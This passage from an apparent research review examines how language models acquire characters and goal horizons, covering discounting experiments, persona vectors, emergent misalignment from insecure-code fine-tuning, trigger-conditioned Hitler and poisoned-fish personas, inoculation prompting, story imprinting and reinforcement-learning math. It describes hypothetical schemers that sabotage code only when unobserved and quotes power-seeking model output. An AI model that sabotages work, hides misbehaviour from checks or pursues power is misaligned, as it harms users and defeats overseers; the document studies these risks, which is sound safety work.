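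The researchers gave agents an age and an appetite for sweets. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for a child than for an adult, and between seven and eight times higher for an elderly person than for an adult. Agents who were neutral about sweets had 3% of the odds of eating of agents who craved them. Over all 19,200 runs, 76% of the agents held out to the end. When the researchers left out age and appetite, nearly all the agents held out.

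So this model was patient by default, and the characters made it impatient. However, Gemini's training data probably includes many accounts of the original experiment, and these often feature a child who gives in to temptation. An agent's surroundings also mattered, as agents that could not see what others were doing had 22% lower odds of eating.

### How patient are the models?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Each model answered as a 35-year-old with a stable job, and again as a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in treatment. The human figures come from a 1999 study by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues.

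| Who answered | Discount rate $k$ | Value today of $100 due in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as an adult with a stable job | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B as an adult with a stable job | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $71 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | $43 |
| People who used heroin | 0.025 | $29 |

Playing a heroin user raised both models' discount rates by a factor of about 1.6, close to the factor of about two between the human groups. But in either role, the models were several times more patient than people. The researchers also tested Claude and Gemini, which had the same low rate as Qwen3-8B. Even this rate isn't extremely low by a banker's standards, since someone who values $100 in 100 days at $86 is asking for a return of 16% in just over three months.

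The models looked much less patient when the method changed. The researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model would switch to waiting. By this measure, Qwen3-4B answering as an ordinary adult had a median discount rate of 0.018, slightly higher than the human figure. When it had to explain its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

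Some of the explanations had little to do with the choices. Playing a heroin user, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days. When the later sum rose to $925, it chose to wait, but gave almost the same argument for taking the money now. A discount rate calculated from such answers summarizes the responses to one set of questions, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a stable trait of the character.

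Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake. When it played a heroin user and explained each choice, it chose to wait on 22 of the original 27 questions, often on the grounds that waiting would help with recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 immediately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that it drew on writing about addiction recovery, which emphasises self-control. Such writing may describe how people in treatment hope to behave more often than how they do. If so, the model learned the character as the text portrays it, much as a model trained on biographies learns to portray great men as having lifelong missions.

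### Time spans inside a model

To find out how a model handles time, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave prompts with stated time horizons to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the smaller model, and recorded its internal activity. In that activity, the horizons lay in order along a line, from seconds to centuries, although the line's direction changed from one part of the prompt to another.

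In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) found a similar order in seven models, using ten horizons from one day to 500 years. Shenk worked on both studies. The spacing was roughly logarithmic, so the step from one year to ten was about as large as the step from ten to a hundred. One of the seven models, Pythia-12B, was only pretrained, which suggests that a model can learn this order from ordinary text.

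Gupta and Shenk also used prompts that never name a time span, so the model had to infer it from the situation. This is closer to how a model must infer a character's horizon, since stories seldom say how many years ahead someone is looking. But their prompts varied only the situation, not the person in it, so the results don't show that a model represents a conqueror's horizon differently from a clerk's.

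In the Qwen model, the ordered time spans turned into a simple preference over the four tokens between the end of the user's message and the beginning of the assistant's reply. At the first token, the model's activity reflected the stated horizon but did not yet separate the prompts where the model would choose the short-term option from those where it would choose the long-term one. By the fourth, the word "assistant", the two groups were clearly separate.

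This could reflect the Assistant's own preference, or just the fact that the model is about to answer. Each prompt offered two options, and the model has to settle on one before it can reply. The reply in this format always belongs to "assistant", so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could compare the same prompts with other speakers' names in that position, preferably in a base model, which has learned to continue dialogue between all sorts of people.

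The researchers could also push the model towards the near or distant future. They trained a classifier to tell short-term from long-term choices using the model's internal activity, then added the direction it found to that activity as the model ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance of the long-term option to 77%.

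The same intervention changed the model's advice. When asked what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge, the model recommended resilience and shared purpose if steered towards the long term, and immediate communication and deadlines if steered towards the short term. Stronger steering made the output incoherent. Another model scored these changes, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings. This is evidence that the direction affects the time horizon of the model's advice, but not necessarily that of its goals, since a consultant can recommend a ten-year plan without caring about the client's long-term future.

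### When the deadline makes no difference

A model can represent a time span without using it to make a choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with their choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. A stated horizon of one, two or five years rules out the larger sum, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose it about half the time. The model mostly chose by position. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same sum in at most 6% of cases.

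The researchers gave the same 960 prompts to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, respected the deadline at least 95% of the time. The Claude models almost always chose the smaller sum for horizons under ten years and the larger one at ten. The researchers interpret this as a simple cut-off rule, but the larger sum arrives at ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch there too. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, because they started choosing by position at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both sums would arrive in time and the larger was plainly better.

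Without any stated horizon, the Qwen model chose the larger sum 96% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 94% and GPT-5.4 88%, and in most cases the order of the options made no difference. Several models therefore lean towards the long term unless something in the prompt changes that. The failures with deadlines matter more for characters. A small model might read that a clerk retires in two years, represent the two years internally, and then have the clerk choose as if retirement made no difference. Gupta and Shenk similarly found that the parts of a model that represented a horizon most strongly were mostly not the parts that used it.

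### How early character traits form

If a model learns how far ahead different characters look, it may learn this early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tracked four traits through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published copies from many stages of pretraining. The traits were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humor.

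At each stage, the researchers had the model continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who had the trait in one version and its opposite in the other. They kept only the texts that another model rated as coherent and in character. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for the opposite from its average for the trait. The difference is a *persona vector*, and adding it to the model's activity should make the trait more pronounced.

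Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's writing was too poor for the method to work, so the traits may have formed earlier. The evil vector was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest ones pointed in a rather different direction from their final versions. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed a broadly similar pattern, though its earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

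None of the four traits is about time, and even the evil one covers characters with different horizons. A sadist may want only immediate pleasure, while a fanatic may be working for a victory centuries away. The researchers sorted the evil texts by motive and found that harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while harm for an ideal stayed rare. Researchers could use the same method to look for a vector for lasting ambition, but nobody appears to have tried it. Gupta and Shenk did not trace how their time directions form during training either.

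### A test of goal horizon

Patience about money is not an open-ended goal. A customer who will wait four months for a larger refund wants nothing more from the shop once the money arrives. The choices in these experiments also don't specify what the money is for, so a model can score as patient just by calculating that waiting yields a good return. Moral beliefs are a little closer to goals, and in *Story Imprinting* (2026) the Assistant adopted some from characters in its training stories. But someone can believe that future generations matter without doing anything for them.

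A better test would look for the point at which a character stops caring. Imagine two librarians, one retiring in two years and the other in ten. Each can give up a free afternoon to improve the catalogue, and readers will benefit on a single later date. The experimenter varies that date and measures how much trouble each librarian will take. We can add one term to the discounting formula:

$$V = s \cdot \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

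where $s$ is the share of the value that remains if the benefit comes after the librarian retires. It equals 1 for any benefit that comes before.

Suppose both librarians have a discount rate of 0.001 and the improvement is worth 100 points if it comes immediately. A benefit one year away is worth 73 points to each of them, and discounting alone reduces a benefit three years away to 48. If the librarian who has retired by then values it at close to zero, while the one still at work values it at 48, the goal ends with the job. If both value it at 48, the goal continues after retirement. The dates and the discount rate are the same for both, so only the retirement can explain a difference.

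Similar comparisons could distinguish all four steps of the scale. For each step, the table gives the pattern to expect from a character whose furthest-reaching goal is on that step.

| Furthest goal | Cares about results after the request, while still in post | After leaving the post | After death or the end of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded by the request | No | No | No |
| Bounded by a role | Yes | No | No |
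| Bounded by a life or project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-ended | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lu and colleagues' 275 roles could supply the characters, and their method of judging whether an answer is in character could filter out bad role-play. The instructions should name a role without mentioning ambition or time, as the finance minister's did. Experimenters would also need to swap the order of the options and include some results that arrive too late to matter, to identify models that can't take a deadline into account. They should also vary who benefits, because a teacher who cares about pupils' lives in 40 years could get the same score as a tyrant who wants to rule in 40 years, even though only the tyrant needs to stay in power.

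A serious weakness of direct questions is that asking a clerk about the year 2100 suggests the clerk ought to care about it. Experimenters could instead let a base model continue a story after the character has finished the task, and count how often the character does something unrequested that brings benefits only later, such as arranging who gets the job next, rather than going home. They could test a post-trained model the same way by giving it spare time, a few tools and no further instructions in a simulated office.

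## How fine-tuning infers a character from the behaviour it is shown

Fine-tuning examples rarely describe the Assistant. Most consist of a request and a reply, and training makes the reply more likely. Under the persona selection model, the reply also counts as evidence about who the Assistant is. An example can therefore change the Assistant's goal horizon only if characters with different horizons would have answered the request differently.

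### Clerk, founder and schemer

Suppose a model plays a clerk 90% of the time, a founder 9% and a schemer 1%. The clerk wants only to finish the request, the founder wants to build a company that will last, and the schemer sabotages work to gain power later. Training then reinforces a helpful reply to a question about train times. All three would give that reply equally often, so their shares stay the same, even if training reinforces a thousand more like it.

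Next, training reinforces a reply that contains sabotaged code. The clerk and the founder would hardly ever give such a reply, but the schemer would give it a fifth of the time.

| Character | Weight before | Probability of the sabotaged reply | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 90% | 0.001 | 0.00090 | 30% |
| Founder | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 3% |
| Schemer | 1% | 0.2 | 0.00200 | 67% |

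By Bayes' rule, each new weight is that character's product divided by the total of all three products, 0.00299. A second sabotaged reply would raise the schemer's weight to 99.8%. The clerk would still be ten times as likely as the founder, because the two are equally likely to sabotage a reply. Most requests in post-training probably don't distinguish them either, since a clerk and a founder would correct the same spelling mistakes.

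Good replies can lower the schemer's probability again. If the schemer writes clean code the other 80% of the time, each clean reply multiplies its odds by about 0.8, and 24 of them bring its probability back to about 1%. But a schemer who sabotages only when nobody is checking would write clean code throughout training, so its odds would not fall.

Fine-tuning changes a real model's parameters in small steps instead of doing this arithmetic, so a single bad reply has much less effect than in the table.

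### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the reply didn't mention. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and, as Marks and colleagues note, said they wanted to take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear when the code was secure or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching.

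In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the character responsible for the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and tested the effect of adding each one to the original model's activity. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

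The new character also depended on the kind of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either obviously or subtly wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Training on the obviously wrong advice more often led to satirical or absurd answers and activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction. This fits the idea that fine-tuning infers a character, because someone who says you should never see a doctor may well be joking.

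Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its private reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. They suggest that training may have drawn on a character the model already had, because a score carries much less information than a written example.

The questions in Wang and colleagues' test partly invite answers about taking over the world, which sounds like an open-ended goal. Five of the 44 questions concern power, including one that asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A different question asks for ways to make money quickly, and a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, which doesn't require looking far ahead. Models trained on insecure code did mention a desire for control more often than those trained on bad advice. But the researchers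 counted a wish for more power as misalignment only if it was malicious or illegal, so their main score doesn't measure how common such wishes were.

Bayes' rule suggests that these characters may have different goal horizons. Suppose the schemer in the table is two characters, a thief who wants money this week and a would-be ruler, with starting weights of 0.9% and 0.1%. If both sabotage code equally often, the thief ends up at 60% and the ruler at 7%. Training on sabotage would increase the ruler's weight by a larger factor than the thief's only if rulers were more likely to sabotage code.

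Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues provide the best evidence that power-seeking characters are involved in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They then tested features one at a time, as Wang and colleagues had done. Most of the features that caused misalignment were related to pursuing power and control. With one feature turned up, a model wrote "One world, one people, all worshipping me". A feature in another model was labelled "Machiavellian Strategist".

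Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, to see what kind of text the models might have learned them from. Many were fan pages about fictional villains, or blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. Others were accounts of coercion and abuse, some in the first person. Even a feature for domination doesn't necessarily represent a desire for lasting power, because an abuser may want only immediate control over one person.

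Fine-tuning on the same documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even when the researchers rewrote them as replies to a user. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material caused misalignment in up to 10% of answers, compared with 4% for pairs based on random documents. One possible explanation is that the villain is already in the model, and the examples mainly have to link it to the Assistant's role. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

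One objection to this explanation is that far more programmers are careless than malicious, so insecure code should suggest a sloppy Assistant. If careless programmers started with a weight of 10% and left security holes as often as the schemer, they would end up with ten times the schemer's weight. The models may have inferred a malicious character instead because the holes in Betley and colleagues' data look deliberate, since the assistant adds them to simple programs for no apparent reason. Still, if the models had stayed harmless, we could easily have said that they inferred a careless character. The original result therefore supports the theory less than it first seems to, and the differences between obvious and subtle errors are more useful evidence.

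### Harmless facts that point to someone

A model can also infer a character from harmless fine-tuning material. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the protective goals of the Terminator in the later films. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. That Terminator's mission is to kill one woman, and the mission would end with her death.

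The same group also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They put the 90 questions in a distinctive format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. In that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of general questions. Without the format, it behaved normally. Hitler hoped for an empire that would last a thousand years, but neither test shows whether the model took on that ambition.

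The model had learned two characters and when to play each. Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Bayes' rule can account for this if one of the possible characters is a cook who is dangerous only around fish, because that character fits all the recipes. So an assistant that seems to care only about the present request could still play a more ambitious character in certain contexts.

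Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, question whether fine-tuned models have acquired characters at all. They asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Ordinary commercial models averaged 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuning multiplied the number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3. A model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was.

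We would expect some of these contradictions if fine-tuning shifts weight among several characters and the model picks one for each conversation. It is harder to explain why the Hitler model was as likely to mention Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A character who believed he was Hitler wouldn't think the user was Hitler too, so the training seems partly to have made the model bring up Hitler in any context. The model trained on insecure code also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, which suggests that the training did some general damage. A single sentence about ruling the world is therefore poor evidence that a fine-tuned model has a lasting goal.

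### Asking for the bad behaviour

If a bad reply matters because of what it implies about the speaker, a good excuse should make it harmless. If the user in the worked example had asked for sabotaged code to show to a class, and all three characters would have provided it 90% of the time, the schemer's weight would have stayed at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which need not teach the child to bully.

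Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and leave it out when they use the model. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to answer in capitals, but still answered in English when the instruction was left out.

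Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. It also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on a dataset in which the assistant merely has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow associates such answers with malice, and that the instruction provides another explanation for them.

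The meaning of the instruction matters. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it had no protective effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training also protect better against it. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before they train anything.

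However, a prompt can often still bring out the character after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated the Hitler model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine out of ten training runs, this nearly or completely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler without special instructions. When they gave it the same instruction again, it called itself Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the character back.

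GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned a class, and almost never otherwise. This shouldn't have happened if all the characters were equally likely to write the code. Either misaligned characters were still somewhat more likely to write it, even for a class, or the model learned something that a simple choice between characters doesn't explain.

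### Stories about other people

*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, tests whether the Assistant can acquire traits from characters it never plays. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6 on short stories in which one person helps another. A language model wrote each story's dialogue first, then the narration around it. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant gives one. The researchers then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations.

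In the first experiment's stories, some helpers give good advice until the other person insults them, then give subtly harmful advice. When 100 of the 6,000 stories were of this kind, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without these stories, it gave harmful advice in less than 1% of conversations with a rude user.

Kimi also picked up the characters' tastes, even when no character stated them. In one set of stories, the narrator describes helpers who seem happy with spreadsheets, and in another, helpers who seem to dread them. Both give equally good advice. Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 66% of the time after fine-tuning on the first set, 16% after the second, and 43% after neutral stories. So fine-tuning on stories about a helpful clerk with a secret long-term ambition, such as founding a dynasty,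 might give the model that ambition too.

The researchers then tested which of two types of character the Assistant would take after. In 4,000 stories the helper is kind, and in another 4,000 dismissive. When someone says "don't", the kind helper starts talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows, with the animals swapped in half of the training runs. The Assistant picked up the kind helper's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%, a result called the *affinity effect*. The gap was smaller when a polite person who asked for help replaced the dismissive helper, at about 30% for the kind helper's habit and 20% for the polite person's.

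The Assistant had learned both habits. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it mostly used the dismissive helper's habit. A base model trained on the same stories showed a similar pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training.

The researchers then used affinity to find out whom the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories in which the name of a university appeared on details such as a cup or sweatshirt. The university was either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, and the characters were otherwise the same. Each group of characters had its own habit, which was mentioning either otters or octopuses. GPT-4.1 picked up the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%. Kimi showed a similar gap in two of three training set-ups, but hardly any in the third, where training changed its parameters in larger steps. The Assistant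 may be closer to elite graduates because it is an expert on many subjects, or because imitating such people helped it do well in post-training.

### Future generations

The last experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closest to goal horizons. In each of 6,000 stories, one character argues about moral priorities. Half of the characters put future generations first, and half put people alive today first. The stories came in three versions that differed only in the characters' universities. In one version, the characters who put the future first were from elite universities. In another, those who put the present first were. In the third, the universities were assigned at random.

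They then asked each model 16 open questions about moral priorities and had it choose one charity from each of 24 pairs. One charity might track new diseases that could cause future outbreaks, while the other distributes malaria nets now. The table shows how often the models favoured the future.

| Training (figures in %) | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi, open questions | Kimi, charities |
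|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 16.3 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| Universities at random | 27.5 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Elite characters put the future first | 54.8 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Elite characters put the present first | 21.1 | 44.8 | 61.8 | 68.5 |

In every column, the models favoured the future more when the elite characters did. The gap between the last two rows ranges from 13 to 34 percentage points. On GPT-4.1's open questions, most of the gap comes from the version in which elite characters put the future first, which scored 54.8% against 27.5% for random universities. On the charities, the same two scores were close (71.8% against 69.2%), and most of the gap comes from the reverse version.

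Training on the random version raised the share of future-focused charity choices by about 50 points in both models, even though its stories gave equal space to both sides. Similar shifts followed training on neutral stories in other experiments, but the cause is unclear. Exposure to arguments about the distant future may matter more here than who makes them.

The experiment also measured opinions and recommendations, which are not the same as goals. The researchers decided which characters went to Yale, so the results don't show that the Assistant is naturally closer to people who look far ahead.

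The same design could test horizons directly. One set of helpers would go home once the request was complete, and the other would stay late to make sure their work outlasted them. The two sets would be equally kind and competent, but each would have its own harmless habit. If the Assistant picked up one set's habit much more often, that would suggest which horizon is closer to its own.

### Selecting a character or changing one

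*Story Imprinting* identifies a possible conflict with the persona selection model. A story about someone who talks about bees is not direct evidence about the Assistant, just as a novel about a murderer doesn't show that its author is one. No familiar character from pretraining talks about bees when told not to do something, so there was probably no such character to select.

Their explanation is that the model matches patterns in its internal state. Its state when someone says "don't" to a kind helper in a story resembles its state when a user says "don't" to the Assistant. Training links the first state to talk of bees, and the link carries over to the second. On this account, human characters can influence the Assistant if they resemble it in the right ways. In early tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans, which is some evidence against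 the idea that the label "AI" matters most.

The two explanations may be compatible. Selection changes $P(c)$, the weight of each character in Bayes' rule, while the stories seem to change $P(y \mid x, c)$, what a given character would do. The Assistant is still a kind helper after training, but kind helpers now talk about bees. Marks and colleagues say that post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it, so their account leaves some room for this, though it predicts emergent misalignment more clearly.

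Other research supports the claim that the characters come from pretraining and remain afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that later training mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. It found that the weakening happens mainly in the step where developers train on pairs of better and worse answers. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove characters such as an impolite one from six models. One standard method made a model much less able to reproduce its earlier rude answers, but when asked to be impolite, it was still almost as rude, in different words. Their own method worked better but somewhat reduced the models' general abilities. So a model can probably still play a character that post-training has made very unlikely, such as the schemer at 1%.

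*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests testing the persona selection model by questioning an assistant's base model to see how much of the assistant's behaviour one can understand that way. This would help with the objection about careless programmers. Before fine-tuning, researchers could ask a base model who would probably have written the examples, and publish the prediction.

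Some evidence suggests that post-training does more than select which character speaks. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user is about to flip a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes. In one example, Claude continued the message with the coin landing on the task it liked 88% of the time and on the other task 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave each result about 50%. The Assistant isn't speaking in this text, so its preferences seem to have spread to the model's predictions about the world. That could happen if the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or if the network has acquired preferences of its own.

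### Which characters gain

Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies favours characters close to the Assistant, because they are the most likely to have given those replies. They are also the characters whose other traits the Assistant picks up most easily. In the role-playing experiments by Lu and colleagues, the closest characters were mostly professionals who work for other people. If their goals usually end when the request or job is done, this kind of training should keep the Assistant's horizon fairly short. A long horizon is still possible, because a kind, well-educated helper with a lifelong mission would be just as close to the Assistant.

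Training on harmful or peculiar replies can favour a very different character if those replies are much more typical of that character than of the Assistant. Insecure code tends to favour villains, whose goals range from robbing a bank to ruling the world. Developers therefore have good reason to look for such examples and remove them from the training data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code.

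A helpful character with long-term goals would be harder to notice. If training text often portrays kind experts as wanting their work to last forever, the Assistant could acquire that wish from characters it already resembles. This could happen even if no fine-tuning example contained a bad answer, so searching for bad answers would not reveal it.

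## How a reward signal shifts the mix of characters

Fine-tuning on written examples favours the characters most likely to have written them. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts, so a character can become more common only if the model sometimes plays it and its attempts score better than other characters' attempts. How much more common it becomes depends largely on whether the other characters can also learn to score well.

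### If every character can improve

Most methods include a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). For one prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives the answer $y$, let $p(y)$ be the probability after training, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Training then tries to maximise

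$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $b$ sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best possible result:

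$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In a proof, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective as $J(p) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term is the same for every $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so no $p$ can do better than $p^*$.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/b}$ in place of the evidence. Without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answers, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse.

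Since the starting model is a mixture of characters, we can add up $p^*$ over the answers that each character would give. A character $c$ with starting weight $P(c)$ ends up with

$$P^*(c) \propto P(c)\sum_y p_0(y \mid c)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

So training multiplies each character's weight by the average of $e^{r/b}$ over the answers that character would have given before training, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

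Suppose the model plays a clerk 90% of the time and a founder 10%. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and $b$ is 0.5.

| | Clerk | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 90% | 10% |
| Pass rate before training | 60% | 70% |
| Average of $e^{r/b}$ | 4.83 | 5.47 |
| Weight after training | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Pass rate after training | 92% | 95% |

The founder barely gains, because the clerk also learns to pass. Making $b$ smaller hardly increases the founder's share. As $b$ approaches zero, the trained model gives only passing answers, in the same proportions as the starting model gave them. Out of 100 answers from the starting model, 54 are passes by the clerk and 7 are passes by the founder, so the founder's share can never exceed 7 in 61, or about 11.5%.

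This ceiling depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. If the founder solves a problem 70% of the time and the clerk solves it once in a thousand tries, the founder's share could reach almost 99%. Very hard tasks can therefore change the mix of characters much more than easy ones.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) treats answering styles similarly. In its analysis, reward on checkable tasks gives more weight to the styles that work well on a given problem, so a style can gain weight on one problem and lose it on another. A model could likewise learn to play the founder when a user asks for a business plan and the clerk when a user asks about a form.

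In long training runs, some developers periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because the growing penalty would otherwise stall progress. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/b}$ again. This has the same effect as a smaller $b$, so the 11.5% ceiling still applies. Fan (2026) proves the same formula for the optimum in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* but notes that practical algorithms only approximate it.

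### If characters cannot improve

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse the opposite extreme. Each character's behaviour is fixed, and training can change only how often the model plays it. Under one version of gradient ascent, called the natural gradient, the weight $w_i$ of a character with average reward $r_i$ changes at the rate

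$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all characters. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how successful types spread through a population.

When there are two characters, the logarithm of the odds between them changes at a constant rate equal to the difference between their rewards. The founder starts at odds of 1 to 9, whose logarithm is about −2.2, and its reward is 0.1 higher. It therefore reaches 50% after about 22 units of time and 90% after about 44. The length of a unit depends on the size of the training steps, but the founder eventually takes over whatever that size is.

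An ordinary gradient shifts the mix more slowly. In the version that Barzdukas and colleagues study, each character has a score, and its weight is proportional to $e$ raised to that score (a "softmax"). The score changes at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar{R})$. The average reward $\bar{R}$ starts at 0.61, so the founder's score rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, and the clerk's falls at 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The log odds therefore grow at 0.018 initially, instead of 0.1. They grow faster as the founder becomes more common, but the founder still needs about 66 units of time to become as common as the clerk.

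The difference is much larger for rare characters. A founder who starts at 0.1% catches up after about 69 units under the natural gradient and about 5,000 under the ordinary one. A real network has no separate parameter for each character, so neither figure is a forecast, but they show that a character's prior weight can matter more than its advantage in reward.

A KL penalty can also stop a fixed character from taking over. If each answer can be traced to the character that gave it, the founder's odds settle at their starting value times $e^{0.1/b}$.

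| Penalty strength $b$ | Founder's final share if both can improve | Founder's final share if neither can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 11.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.5% | 45.1% |
| 0.02 | 11.5% | 94.3% |

Whether the characters can learn matters a great deal under a weak penalty but hardly at all under a strong one. Developers can't always use a strong penalty, because it may also prevent the model from learning the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the strongest penalty kept answers varied on a meal-planning task without hurting performance. But on a mathematical task, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight tries, compared with 82% under a different method of preserving variety.

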